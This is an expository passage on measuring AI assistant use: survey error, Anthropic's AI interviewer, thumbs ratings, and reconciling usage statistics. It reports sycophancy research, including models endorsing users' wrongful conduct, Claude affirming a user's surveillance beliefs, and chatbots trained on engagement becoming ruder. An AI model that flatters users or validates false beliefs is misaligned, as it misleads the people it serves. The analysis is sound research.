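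Wording error occurs when a question's phrasing changes the answers. In a repeated survey, it can appear as a sudden jump or drop in the results when the wording changes. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) puts use of ChatGPT among US adults at 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Until 2025, Pew asked those who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. In 2026, it changed the question and included other chatbots. The figure kept rising at about the same pace, so the new wording probably didn't create the trend.

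The figures for age groups are harder to interpret. Among adults under 30, use rose by 15 points in 2025 and by only 3 in 2026, while among those 65 and over it rose by 4 points and then by 9. Perhaps most young people who wanted to use ChatGPT already had. But the new question could also have affected the two groups differently, and we can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. Pew could have found out by asking a random half of the respondents the old question and the rest the new one.

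Recall error depends on the period a question covers. People forget ordinary events and often remember older events as more recent than they were. Signs of recall error include answers that cluster at round numbers such as 10 or 20, and answers that don't match across periods, such as five uses in the past week but only ten in the past month. For something as frequent as chatting with an assistant, questions about yesterday or the most recent occasion are usually better than questions about a typical month.

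The most recent occasion a user describes also depends on when the team asks. Ruth would describe an essay on a Monday, and perhaps a recipe on a Friday. A company that surveys students should therefore spread its invitations over the week and the term. For rarer uses, an event can mark the period more clearly than dates do. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about that election.

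Asking about the right period doesn't help if people never noticed they were using AI. When Pew asked people whether they read the AI summaries above search results, 10% weren't sure. To find out how accurate people's memories are, researchers need records of the same people's use. Anthropic may now combine interview answers with summaries of a participant's Claude use.

### How Anthropic Interviewer works

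Anthropic Interviewer is meant to collect detailed answers to open questions from far more people than human interviewers could reach. Researchers first give Claude a goal, their hypotheses and guidance on good interviewing. Claude drafts an ordered list of questions, and the researchers edit it. Claude then interviews each participant in a text chat, asking the planned questions and following up on their answers. Afterwards, a researcher works with Claude to answer the original research questions and pick out quotations. A separate AI tool groups the themes and counts how many participants raised each one.

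Anthropic first tested the tool on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. It recruited them through crowdworking sites, where people do small online tasks for pay, but all the participants had another main job. In the general group, 86% reported that AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work, but 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future.

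In the general group, 69% mentioned the social stigma that can come with using AI at work, and 70% of creative workers mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgement. One fact-checker stayed silent when a colleague said they hated AI, and told nobody about using it. People who hide their use from colleagues have a reason to under-report it in surveys, especially if they think a manager might see the answers. If a staff survey finds little AI use, the reason may be that staff don't want to admit to it.

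This kind of under-reporting is an example of social desirability error, in which people adjust their answers towards what others would approve of. One sign is that people admit to more when a survey is anonymous, or report more use among their colleagues than for themselves. Another is that a person's general statement sounds better than the examples they then give. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, but many then described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas. Asking for an example is therefore an easy way to check an answer that makes the respondent look good.

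It is unclear whether an AI interviewer reduces or increases this error. According to the appendix that benn quotes, participants in the later study talked about grief, money troubles and mental health crises that Anthropic's human researchers rarely hear about. Anthropic suggests that it is easy to be vulnerable when no person is listening, though it grants that the questions may have helped. But participants may also want to please the interviewer. In the first test, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, which is suspiciously high. Crowdworkers may be used to keeping clients happy.

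### The interviews with 80,508 Claude users

In December 2025 Anthropic offered the interview to Claude users for a week. It kept 80,508 interviews, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. Two participants have published their transcripts, which show the same main questions in the same order. The interviewer first asked what the person had last used a chatbot for. It then asked what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything in their life, and why that mattered to them. Next it asked for a time when AI had felt like a step towards this vision, and how AI might develop in ways that would go against it. Finally, it returned to an earlier answer and asked if they had anything to add.

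Claude sorted each person's main hope into one category but could record several worries for the same person. People raised 2.3 worries on average, so the two columns below can't be compared. The table gives all nine hopes and the nine most common worries, as Anthropic reported them.

| Main hope | Share | Worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
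| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak governance | 14.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
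| Creative expression | 5.6% | Loss of meaning and creativity | 11.7% |

Two of the worries are about the assistant's behaviour, which makes them especially relevant to anyone training one. Almost as many people worried that AI is too permissive or agreeable (10.8%) as worried that it is too restricted (11.7%). A company can't decide how readily its assistant should refuse by counting these complaints, but it can use the interviews to learn which refusals annoyed people and which flattery misled them.

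The ranking of hopes depends heavily on the follow-up questions. In *what the ai*, the second published transcript, the participant wanted help with the technical side of 3D modelling. When asked for the larger hope behind this, they said they wanted to work on their own games more often. Similarly, participants who first wished for productivity often went on to wish for family time. An office worker in Colombia, for example, valued being more efficient because it had left time to cook with their mother. If Claude had classified only first answers, the share for professional excellence would probably have been higher and the share for time freedom lower.

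Both kinds of answer are useful. The first is close to a request for a feature, while the second helps a company choose between versions of that feature. If someone wants help with email so they can get home earlier, a short draft they can send will suit them better than an assistant that keeps suggesting improvements.

The transcripts also show how the interviewer could influence the answers. In both, it asked people to describe a time when AI had felt like a step towards their vision, which assumes there was one. Anthropic reported that 81% answered yes, but a neutral question might well have produced a lower figure. The interviewer also praised answers and restated them in stronger terms. The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* said that talking to a chatbot during a stressful period had left them "in a pretty bad mental space". The interviewer called this "losing your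 sense of self", words the participant hadn't used. A classifier that reads the whole transcript could count the interviewer's interpretation as part of the answer.

The opening message may have had the opposite effect on some topics, because it asked people not to share anything private, such as health details. Some people did anyway, but others presumably didn't, so the study may understate how many people want help with their health.

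### How to code the answers

Coding means assigning open answers to categories so that a team can count them. Coding error occurs when the coder misreads an answer or the categories don't fit it. Disagreement between two careful coders is one sign of it. Pew Research Center sensibly requires a model to code about as well as its trained staff before it will use the model's results. When it used a model to categorise 24,000 descriptions of podcast episodes, it compared the output with its researchers' coding of more than 2,000 randomly selected descriptions.

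Even accurately coded interviews can support different conclusions. Anthropic published the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews and reported mostly positive sentiment. *We ran Anthropic's interviews through structured LLM analysis*, a post by jp8585 on the forum Hacker News, reported that 85.7% of the same people had unresolved tensions, such as one between efficiency and quality. Both findings can be true, because someone can be glad to have a tool and still be uneasy about it. The second analysis was possible because Anthropic published the transcripts. When a company publishes only percentages, readers have to trust how it categorized the answers.

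The rating scale can also skew how readers interpret a result. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude rated how much more productive people seemed to be with AI on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant a loss, a 2 meant no change, and 3 to 7 meant increasingly large gains. Readers who assume that 4 is neutral will therefore underestimate the gain represented by the average of 5.1. The average also doesn't cover the 42% of people whose answers gave no clear indication. Anthropic acknowledges that its results depend on what people happened to mention, and recommends checking them with structured surveys.

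Critics have objected that Claude both conducted the interviews and coded the answers. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* makes this objection to the economics analysis. The objection is fair, but the direction of the bias isn't obvious, because Claude tends to find too much fault when it judges conversations. According to the appendix that benn quotes, Anthropic checked the main study's classifiers by hand. Such a check is most convincing if the people doing it code the answers without seeing Claude's labels. Running a second company's model on the same sample would also help.

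Recruitment is a more serious weakness. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* points out that the participants were active Claude users and that the interviewer, an Anthropic product, asked about positive visions first. Participants also knew that Anthropic would use their answers in building Claude, which gave people with a complaint a reason to take part. A random sample of 80,508 would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but this figure means little when participants chose themselves.

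Anthropic concedes that interviewing active users and the order of the questions may have made the answers more positive. It defends a narrower finding, that people who hope for a benefit from AI often fear the matching harm. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about depending on it. Anthropic argues that if the interview had created this pattern, it should be about equally strong for every topic, but the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. This is a reasonable argument that the pattern is at least partly real. It doesn't show that Claude users who declined the interview feel the same way, and it doesn't address whether the answers were too positive overall.

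benn has a different worry, which is that a company can process 80,000 interviews without anyone being changed by what people said. He contrasts them with a World Bank study of poverty in the 1990s, whose researchers met people face to face and often wrote up their notes until dawn. A company can do something about this fairly cheaply by having the people who design the assistant read a few dozen whole transcripts, chosen at random so that they don't see only the most moving ones.

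### What the general public says

Respondents to surveys of the general public are much less positive about AI than the Claude users in the interviews. Claude rated 67% of the people it interviewed as positive about AI overall. In Pew's February survey, reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), 16% expected AI to benefit society and 40% expected it to harm society over the next 20 years. Claude rated the tone of conversations with people worldwide, while Pew asked Americans for a prediction, but the gap is still too wide to treat Claude users as representative of the public.

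Different questions can also produce large gaps. In the Public Record, 64% of Americans were worried about losing jobs to AI, while 22% of Claude users raised jobs and the economy in interviews, even though that category was broader. The format probably explains much of the difference. YouGov gave people a list of 20 harms, and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", while the interviewer waited for people to bring up the subject themselves. Using AI may also reduce worry, since 54% of survey respondents who used it at work every day were worried, against 70% of those who didn't use it at all, but 54% is still more than twice the share in the interviews.

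The hopes differ as well. Nearly half of Americans (48%) put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, but societal transformation, which includes cures, was the main hope of only 9.4% of the people Claude interviewed. Claude had asked what AI could do in their own lives, and a healthy person is unlikely to mention curing cancer. Therapy and reducing loneliness were at the bottom of the Public Record's list, whereas personal transformation, which covers emotional support, came second in the interviews. Embarrassment may explain some of this difference. People who have found comfort in an assistant may also value it in a way that others can't imagine.

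Both public surveys found low trust in AI companies, although they recruited participants and worded their questions differently. In the Public Record, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% in Pew's survey distrusted the companies. A result found with two different methods is less likely to be a product of either one.

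People can also think an AI is capable and still not want it. In the Public Record, 75% of respondents believed AI could do research at least as well as people. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs, even for the tasks at which they rated AI most highly, such as research and data analysis.

Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults shows how much opinions about a use of chatbots depend on who is asked. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reported that nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. People who had found it useless had probably stopped, so they would be missing from this group. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), which drew on the same survey, reported that more Americans thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social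 and mental health support than thought they help. Many of those who said chatbots hurt would never have used them this way. A company deciding how its assistant should respond to lonely people would learn more by asking people who have tried chatbots for such support, including those who gave up.

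## How to read ratings given inside the product

An in-product rating is an opinion, like a survey answer. Like a usage record, it comes from real use, so the user doesn't have to remember anything. Its weakness is that it covers only one reply at one moment. Ruth's thumbs up on a Sunday evening records only her opinion of that evening's essay.

### What each kind of rating records

Users decide when to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. On Claude.ai, pressing either one sends Anthropic the full text of the conversation, so its researchers can see what the user was reacting to. In a sample of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that 79.8% were rated thumbs up.

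The company decides when an assistant shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Because the same user judges both, it matters less whether she is generous or hard to please. But the reply she prefers can still be bad, and she usually chooses before trying a suggested recipe or running the code.

Public comparison sites, such as Chatbot Arena, use the same format. A visitor types a request, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores, typically on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A model with a 70-point lead ranks clearly above its rival but still loses about 40% of the votes between them. The voters are volunteers, and many probably invent requests to test the models, so their votes are weak evidence of what a particular company's users want.

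The fourth kind of rating doesn't require the user to click a button. A classifier labels the user's next message, counting "thanks, that worked" as satisfaction and "no, I meant the other file" as dissatisfaction. These ratings are plentiful, but they are estimates of opinions that users didn't choose to give.

### Who presses the buttons

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate a reply 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users 3% of the time. The company receives 80 thumbs up (1% of 8,000) and 60 thumbs down (3% of 2,000), so only 57% of its ratings are positive. This is rating selection bias. Like its counterpart in surveys, non-response error, it doesn't shrink with a larger sample.

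The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one:

odds among ratings = true odds × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users)

Suppose 80% of replies satisfy users, but satisfied users rate only a third as often as dissatisfied ones. The true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1, but the odds in the ratings are 4 × 1/3, or 1.33 to 1, so 57% of ratings are positive. The company sees only the ratings. If both groups rated equally often, the same ratings would mean that 57% of replies satisfied users. If satisfied users rated three times as often as dissatisfied ones, they would mean that 31% did.

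Comparing two versions of an assistant is safer if the company assigns users to them at random. If a new version satisfied 85% of users and rating habits stayed the same, 65% of its ratings would be positive, so the better version would score higher. But a new version can also change who rates. Suppose it satisfies no more people than the old one but flatters them, and satisfied users now press the button 2% of the time. The company would receive 160 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, or 73% positive, which would look like a large improvement.

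Trends in ratings have the same weakness. The positive share of Claude's ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Better models are a likely reason, but software development also made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations. If programmers are harder to please than other users, that shift alone would have raised the figure. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people send feedback about those mistakes, which changes the mix of the remaining feedback.

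A company can measure the bias in thumbs ratings by asking a small random sample of users about the reply they just received and making sure that most of them answer. Comparing their answers with the thumbs ratings on similar replies shows how much more likely satisfied users are to rate than dissatisfied ones, or the reverse.

### Reading satisfaction from the next message

Few people use the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers then had a language model classify the sentiment of every message that followed a reply. It labeled about 7% of all turns negative and about 1% positive, which gave more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons.

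To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages of each kind. They agreed with the model on 85% of the negative messages, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. The model tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger, so they added a step to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text. The neutral messages are a bigger problem because about three-quarters of all turns had that label. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, the model missed more than twice as many signals as it found. A third of conversations also had no second message to analyse.

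High accuracy figures can also mislead. *WildFeedback* (2024) reported that GPT-4 recognised signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, with 91.7% accuracy, measured against expert annotations. But its precision and recall were both around 73%, so about 27% of the messages it labelled satisfied were not, and it missed about 27% of those that were. For these figures to be consistent, roughly 15% of the messages must have shown satisfaction, so a classifier that never found any would have been about 85% accurate.

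The balance of good and bad depends heavily on what counts as feedback. The Google developers sent about seven negative messages for each positive one. Chatterji and colleagues found the reverse for ChatGPT, with positive follow-ups more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). ChatGPT may have pleased its users more, but people also tend to correct a bad answer and accept a good one without comment. Some researchers treat that silence as approval. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) tells its model to count moving on to the next stage as positive feedback. A company can track its own ratio over time but shouldn't compare it with another company's.

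Differences between topics are more informative, though they also need care. In the ChatGPT data, the ratio was about seven to one for self-expression but only about two to one for technical help and multimedia. "Asking" messages also scored better than others, both in the classifier's ratings and in users' direct feedback, according to a passage of the paper quoted in National Review. Part of the gap probably reflects how easily people can check a reply. A programmer finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, while someone who asks whether her sister treats her unfairly may never find out that the answer was wrong. ChatGPT may also have been better at conversation than at code.

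### What ratings are good for

Ratings are most reliable when users can judge a reply on the spot. Someone who asks how to kill a process on her computer and gets a refusal knows at once that the assistant has failed, as does someone who asks for a table and gets three paragraphs. Suppose a new release wrongly refuses 10,000 harmless requests a day, and users press thumbs down on 3% of those refusals. The company has 300 complaints by the evening, many with the conversation attached. A monthly survey might take weeks to reveal the problem and would depend on people remembering what they had asked.

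Nam and colleagues recommend inferred satisfaction for a similar purpose, mainly as a filter to find conversations worth studying rather than as a measure of how satisfied people are. This seems right, because a team looking for faults reads or analyses the flagged conversations anyway and so can tolerate false alarms. It also doesn't need to know what share of all faults it has found.

The same researchers found that developers whose messages were more negative in the first weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the following ones, but the correlation was only 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in who returned. Frustrated people may keep using a tool because their work requires it. Negative conversations were also longer, at about ten turns compared with four for neutral ones, so a product team that treats long conversations as a sign of engagement could be counting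 people who are struggling.

Users can also be annoyed by a correct reply or pleased with a subtly wrong one. They tend to find out eventually whether code was correct, but they may never find out with personal advice.

### High ratings for conversations that may harm users

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm of this kind in their 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate or her judgements and actions don't fit her own values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have this effect. A smaller model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the disempowerment potential of each remaining conversation as none,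 mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | What it covers | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant supports false or doubtful beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the assistant to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

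These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Even with a good deal of error, the differences between topics would remain. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development.

In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of organised surveillance, treating coincidences as proof. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users typically asked for these answers, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I say", and seldom objected to them.

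Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to conversations that users had rated. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had acted against her values or made a judgement that was not her own. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to write that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated their conversations above average, and most expressed no regret.

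Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users perceive these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. That goes a little further than the evidence, because nobody asked the same people twice. The signs of a distorted action often include an expression of regret, so the poor ratings of those conversations are unsurprising. The researchers could see regret only if the user came back to the same conversation to express it. In the December sample, signs of a distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Many other users may have regretted sending a message, or been glad they did, without telling Claude.

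The high ratings are also open to doubt. People who have just had an emotional conversation may be more willing to press thumbs up, and the flattery example above shows that this could raise the share of positive ratings without any increase in satisfaction. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, so higher ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

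Some of what counts as disempowering may be good help. In one of the conversations the researchers invented for a related test, a user had a report due, hadn't eaten by one in the afternoon and asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply told her to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gave much the same advice but left the decision to her. The researchers' grader classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment, though many people in her position would reasonably prefer it. If the rated conversations contained many cases like this, some of the extra thumbs up were deserved.

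### Experiments on sycophantic advice

An experiment can avoid the question of who chooses to rate by asking every participant for a rating. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments that did this, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, as the person whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model that either supported or criticised them.

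Afterwards, all participants rated how right they (or the person they were imagining) had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and how good the replies were. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with sycophantic replies than with critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
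| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Neither a friendlier tone nor a label attributing the reply to an AI changed how people judged the dispute, although they trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them. Participants often described the sycophantic model as fair or objective, which suggests that many hadn't noticed the flattery.

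For the live chat in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable". They didn't include a neutral model, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. The researchers also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong. The first two experiments are better evidence of harm because outsiders had judged the disputes, but participants only imagined being involved in them.

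The small difference in quality scores may be the most useful result for anyone reading ratings. In the live chat, a model that always took people's side scored only about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than one that always condemned them. Users evidently don't reject criticism outright, but even a small shared preference matters if a company trains on it. People who talked to the sycophantic model were also less willing to repair the relationship, by roughly half a point on the same scale. A company that looked only at the quality scores would have picked that model and missed this drop.

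Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases. These tests date from March to August 2025 and cover older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next, though not to zero. The finding that people rate flattery highly doesn't depend on which models are current.

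### Training on feedback from conversations

Researchers were trying to learn from users' replies before ChatGPT existed. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reported on a classifier that predicted whether users were satisfied. In a dataset where people wrote out what was wrong with a bad reply, its accuracy was about 75% using only the conversation and the chatbot's reply, and about 95% when it could also use the person's next message. With ordinary users, who didn't have to explain themselves, the next message raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from about 65 to 71.

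The following year, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested what happens when developers choose different signals. Training a chatbot to produce replies that led to long conversations gave it a 12-point lead over the original in human evaluations, but also tended to make it more controversial or unfriendly. The worst signal in this respect was whether the user replied at all, possibly because provocative messages get answers. When the researchers combined length with signs of joy, the lead was 9.5 points and the share of controversial messages fell from 17% to 8.5%. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have chosen the chatbot trained on length alone, even though it was ruder.

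In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a paper led by Mrinank Sharma, showed that models tend to favour answers people will rate highly over answers that are true. It warned mostly about agreement on matters of fact. Researchers have since studied models' approval of users' conduct and of users' beliefs about their own lives, where there is often no fact to check. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that the problem could reach a widely used product.

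Training on human preferences doesn't always make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 requests designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering replies among its picks barely changed as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured them. The reward model was therefore less biased towards such replies than the thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't reduce them either. The researchers' grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, so the test could have missed a small effect.

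Another approach is to use what people write in their feedback as well as whether it is positive or negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried this in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, with conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a similar public collection. Knowing that a user had wanted a clarification, for example, improved a model's performance on short questions that people had written as a test, but not on longer and more complex questions, which are closer to much of what people use assistants for at work.

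One possible reason is that feedback on a long task often concerns only a small part of it. If someone asks for a ten-page report and replies "the second table is wrong", training the model to avoid the whole report would also discourage the nine pages they liked. The user's next message may not be feedback at all, since people change their minds, add details they forgot or move on. A person reading the exchange can usually tell these apart, so such messages are useful for finding faults to investigate even when they are too noisy to train on directly.

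## Checking whether an apparent disagreement is real

Before a team decides which of two figures to trust, it should check that they measure the same thing. For example, a product manager might read that a fifth of young American adults get emotional support from chatbots, and also that relationships and personal reflection take up about 2% of ChatGPT messages. Both figures can be correct, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of messages. The difference doesn't by itself show that people exaggerate in surveys or that the company's software fails to detect distress.

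### What to compare

The team should compare the studies' populations, units counted, category definitions, periods and products. For each difference, it should estimate whether the difference raises or lowers the figures, and roughly by how much. Any two studies differ in some way, so without these estimates the team could use a difference to dismiss any result it dislikes.

A study's population is everyone it could have counted. For conversation records, this depends on how the researchers obtained the conversations. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses several public collections, including ShareChat, which contains conversations whose links people had made public. It treats these collections as evidence only of publicly visible demand. Few people publish a conversation about their divorce, so a count of ShareChat conversations would probably understate how often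 people ask about divorce.

The unit is usually people, conversations or messages. Confusing them can produce enormous gaps, as the numbers below show.

Two studies can seem to disagree because they report shares of different totals. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people were delegating more tasks to Claude, while "doing" was shrinking as a share of ChatGPT messages. Deming (2025), a co-author of the ChatGPT study, explained in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that the two companies had given their models different instructions. More importantly, Anthropic had classified only messages that matched a job task, while his team had classified all of them. Personal use of ChatGPT was growing faster than work use, and personal messages are less often "doing", so its share of all messages could fall even if people were delegating more at work.

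Differences in time period matter most when use is changing quickly. Writing made up 28.1% of ChatGPT messages over the whole study, but Deming reports that it fell from 34% to 24% within a year. A survey from the end of that year could differ from the overall figure by four points even if both were accurate.

Products attract different users and handle requests differently. Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, compares three figures for coding: 36% of Anthropic's sample, 8% of his own collection of forum posts and 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. He attributes part of the gap to Claude's early reputation as a coding assistant and part to Anthropic's category, which also includes mathematics.

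Two figures can also differ because software misclassified some conversations or a sample was small, so the team should allow for both. If a gap remains after these checks, either people misreported what they do or their actions really differ from their wishes.

### How 20% of people can be 0.4% of messages

Suppose 100 users each send 50 messages, and only 20 of them seek emotional support, in one message each. A survey asking whether people had ever sought support would give 20% if everyone answered accurately. A count of messages would give 20 out of 5,000, or 0.4%.

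The share of conversations falls in between. If each user's 50 messages make up ten conversations of five messages, 20 of the 1,000 conversations contain a request for support, which is 2%. But the figure could be zero if the software assigns each conversation a single main subject, because the other four messages in each of those 20 conversations may be about something else.

When everyone sends the same number of messages, the conversion is simple:

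share of messages = share of people × share of those people's messages that are on the subject

In the example, 20% of people seek support and devote 2% of their messages to it. If everyone sends the same number of messages, support accounts for 20% × 2% = 0.4% of the total. If each person who seeks support sends three times as many messages as each person who doesn't, and still devotes 2% of them to it, the share rises to about 0.9%.

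The share of people who have used an assistant for a given purpose also grows with the length of the period, even if the share of conversations for that purpose stays the same. Suppose each conversation has a 1% chance of being about emotional support, whoever starts it. About 10% of users will have sought support at least once after ten conversations each, and about 63% after a hundred, though support still makes up only 1% of conversations. This is one reason questions about whether people have "ever" done something give such high figures.

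The same thing happens with real data. OpenAI reported that a little over 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare, but that one in four regular users sent such a message each week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*. Companies can also confuse messages with conversations. OpenAI's announcement of the ChatGPT study gave the sample as 1.5 million conversations, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes it as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, so the announcement's figure was probably for messages.

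### Health in the Rutgers panel

An apparent disagreement is easier to check when one dataset records people, conversations and subjects together. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which began publishing results in October 2026, uses a panel of people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations with researchers. The figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A language model assigned each conversation one of 28 main subjects based on the user's side of it.

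Health was the largest subject, at 10.2% of conversations, but the share was 22% when a classifier checked every conversation for health content. The 22% includes emotional support, which accounted for 20% of the health conversations, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Without it, the share would still be almost 18%, so most of the difference must come from other conversations that touch on health without having it as their main subject.

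Almost half the people in the panel (49%) had discussed health with ChatGPT at least once, whether it was the conversation's main subject or a secondary one. This figure comes from the list of 28 subjects, so it shouldn't be paired with the 22%. The wider classifier might well have found health in the records of more than half the panel.

The panel averaged about 52 conversations per person over the year. About half the people had no health conversations, and the rest averaged roughly 11 that were mainly about health. If everyone had used ChatGPT equally often and been equally interested in health, nearly all of them would have had a health conversation. Either some people ask about health far more often than others, or a minority of heavy users supplied most of the conversations. A company needs the 49% to estimate how many people a better health answer would reach, and the 10.2% or the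 22% to estimate how many conversations it would affect.

The panel's political figures seem to contradict a survey because the two measure different things. Rutgers University found that 47% of the panel had at least one political conversation, whereas Van Green reported that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 election. Van Green's figure is a share of all adults, including those who never use chatbots. Elections are also a small part of what Rutgers counted. Its category covers politics, government and law, and 53% of the conversations in it concerned someone's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, while 43% concerned society more broadly. Someone who asked a chatbot how to renew a passport would count towards the 47%, but could truthfully tell a pollster that she doesn't use chatbots for election information.

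Timing matters in this panel too. Questions about schoolwork climbed in late August and fell by half over the winter break, so a September survey and December records would show different amounts of schoolwork even if both were accurate. Health's share of conversations peaked at about one in eight around five and six in the morning. A survey shown mid-morning, when work questions peak, would reach people when they are thinking about other things.

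Everyone in the panel chose to hand over a year of conversations. People with the most private conversations were probably less willing to do so, which would make the panel's figures for health and emotional support too low.

### Emotional support and companionship

Surveys and the press have suggested that people use AI for emotional support a great deal. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports its title finding from a February survey, and Verasight's *When people use AI for health* gives a higher figure. Zao-Sanders had ranked "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI in a *Harvard Business Review* article, based on posts on forums such as Reddit. Deming objected that this was not at all true in ChatGPT's records. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) also found that such uses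 made up a small share.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 20% | US adults under 30 | Getting emotional support from chatbots | Ever, asked February 2026 |
| Verasight | 42% | 353 respondents | Talking through feelings with AI | Ever, asked September 2025 |
| Zao-Sanders | About 4% | Forum data | Therapy and companionship | 2025 ranking |
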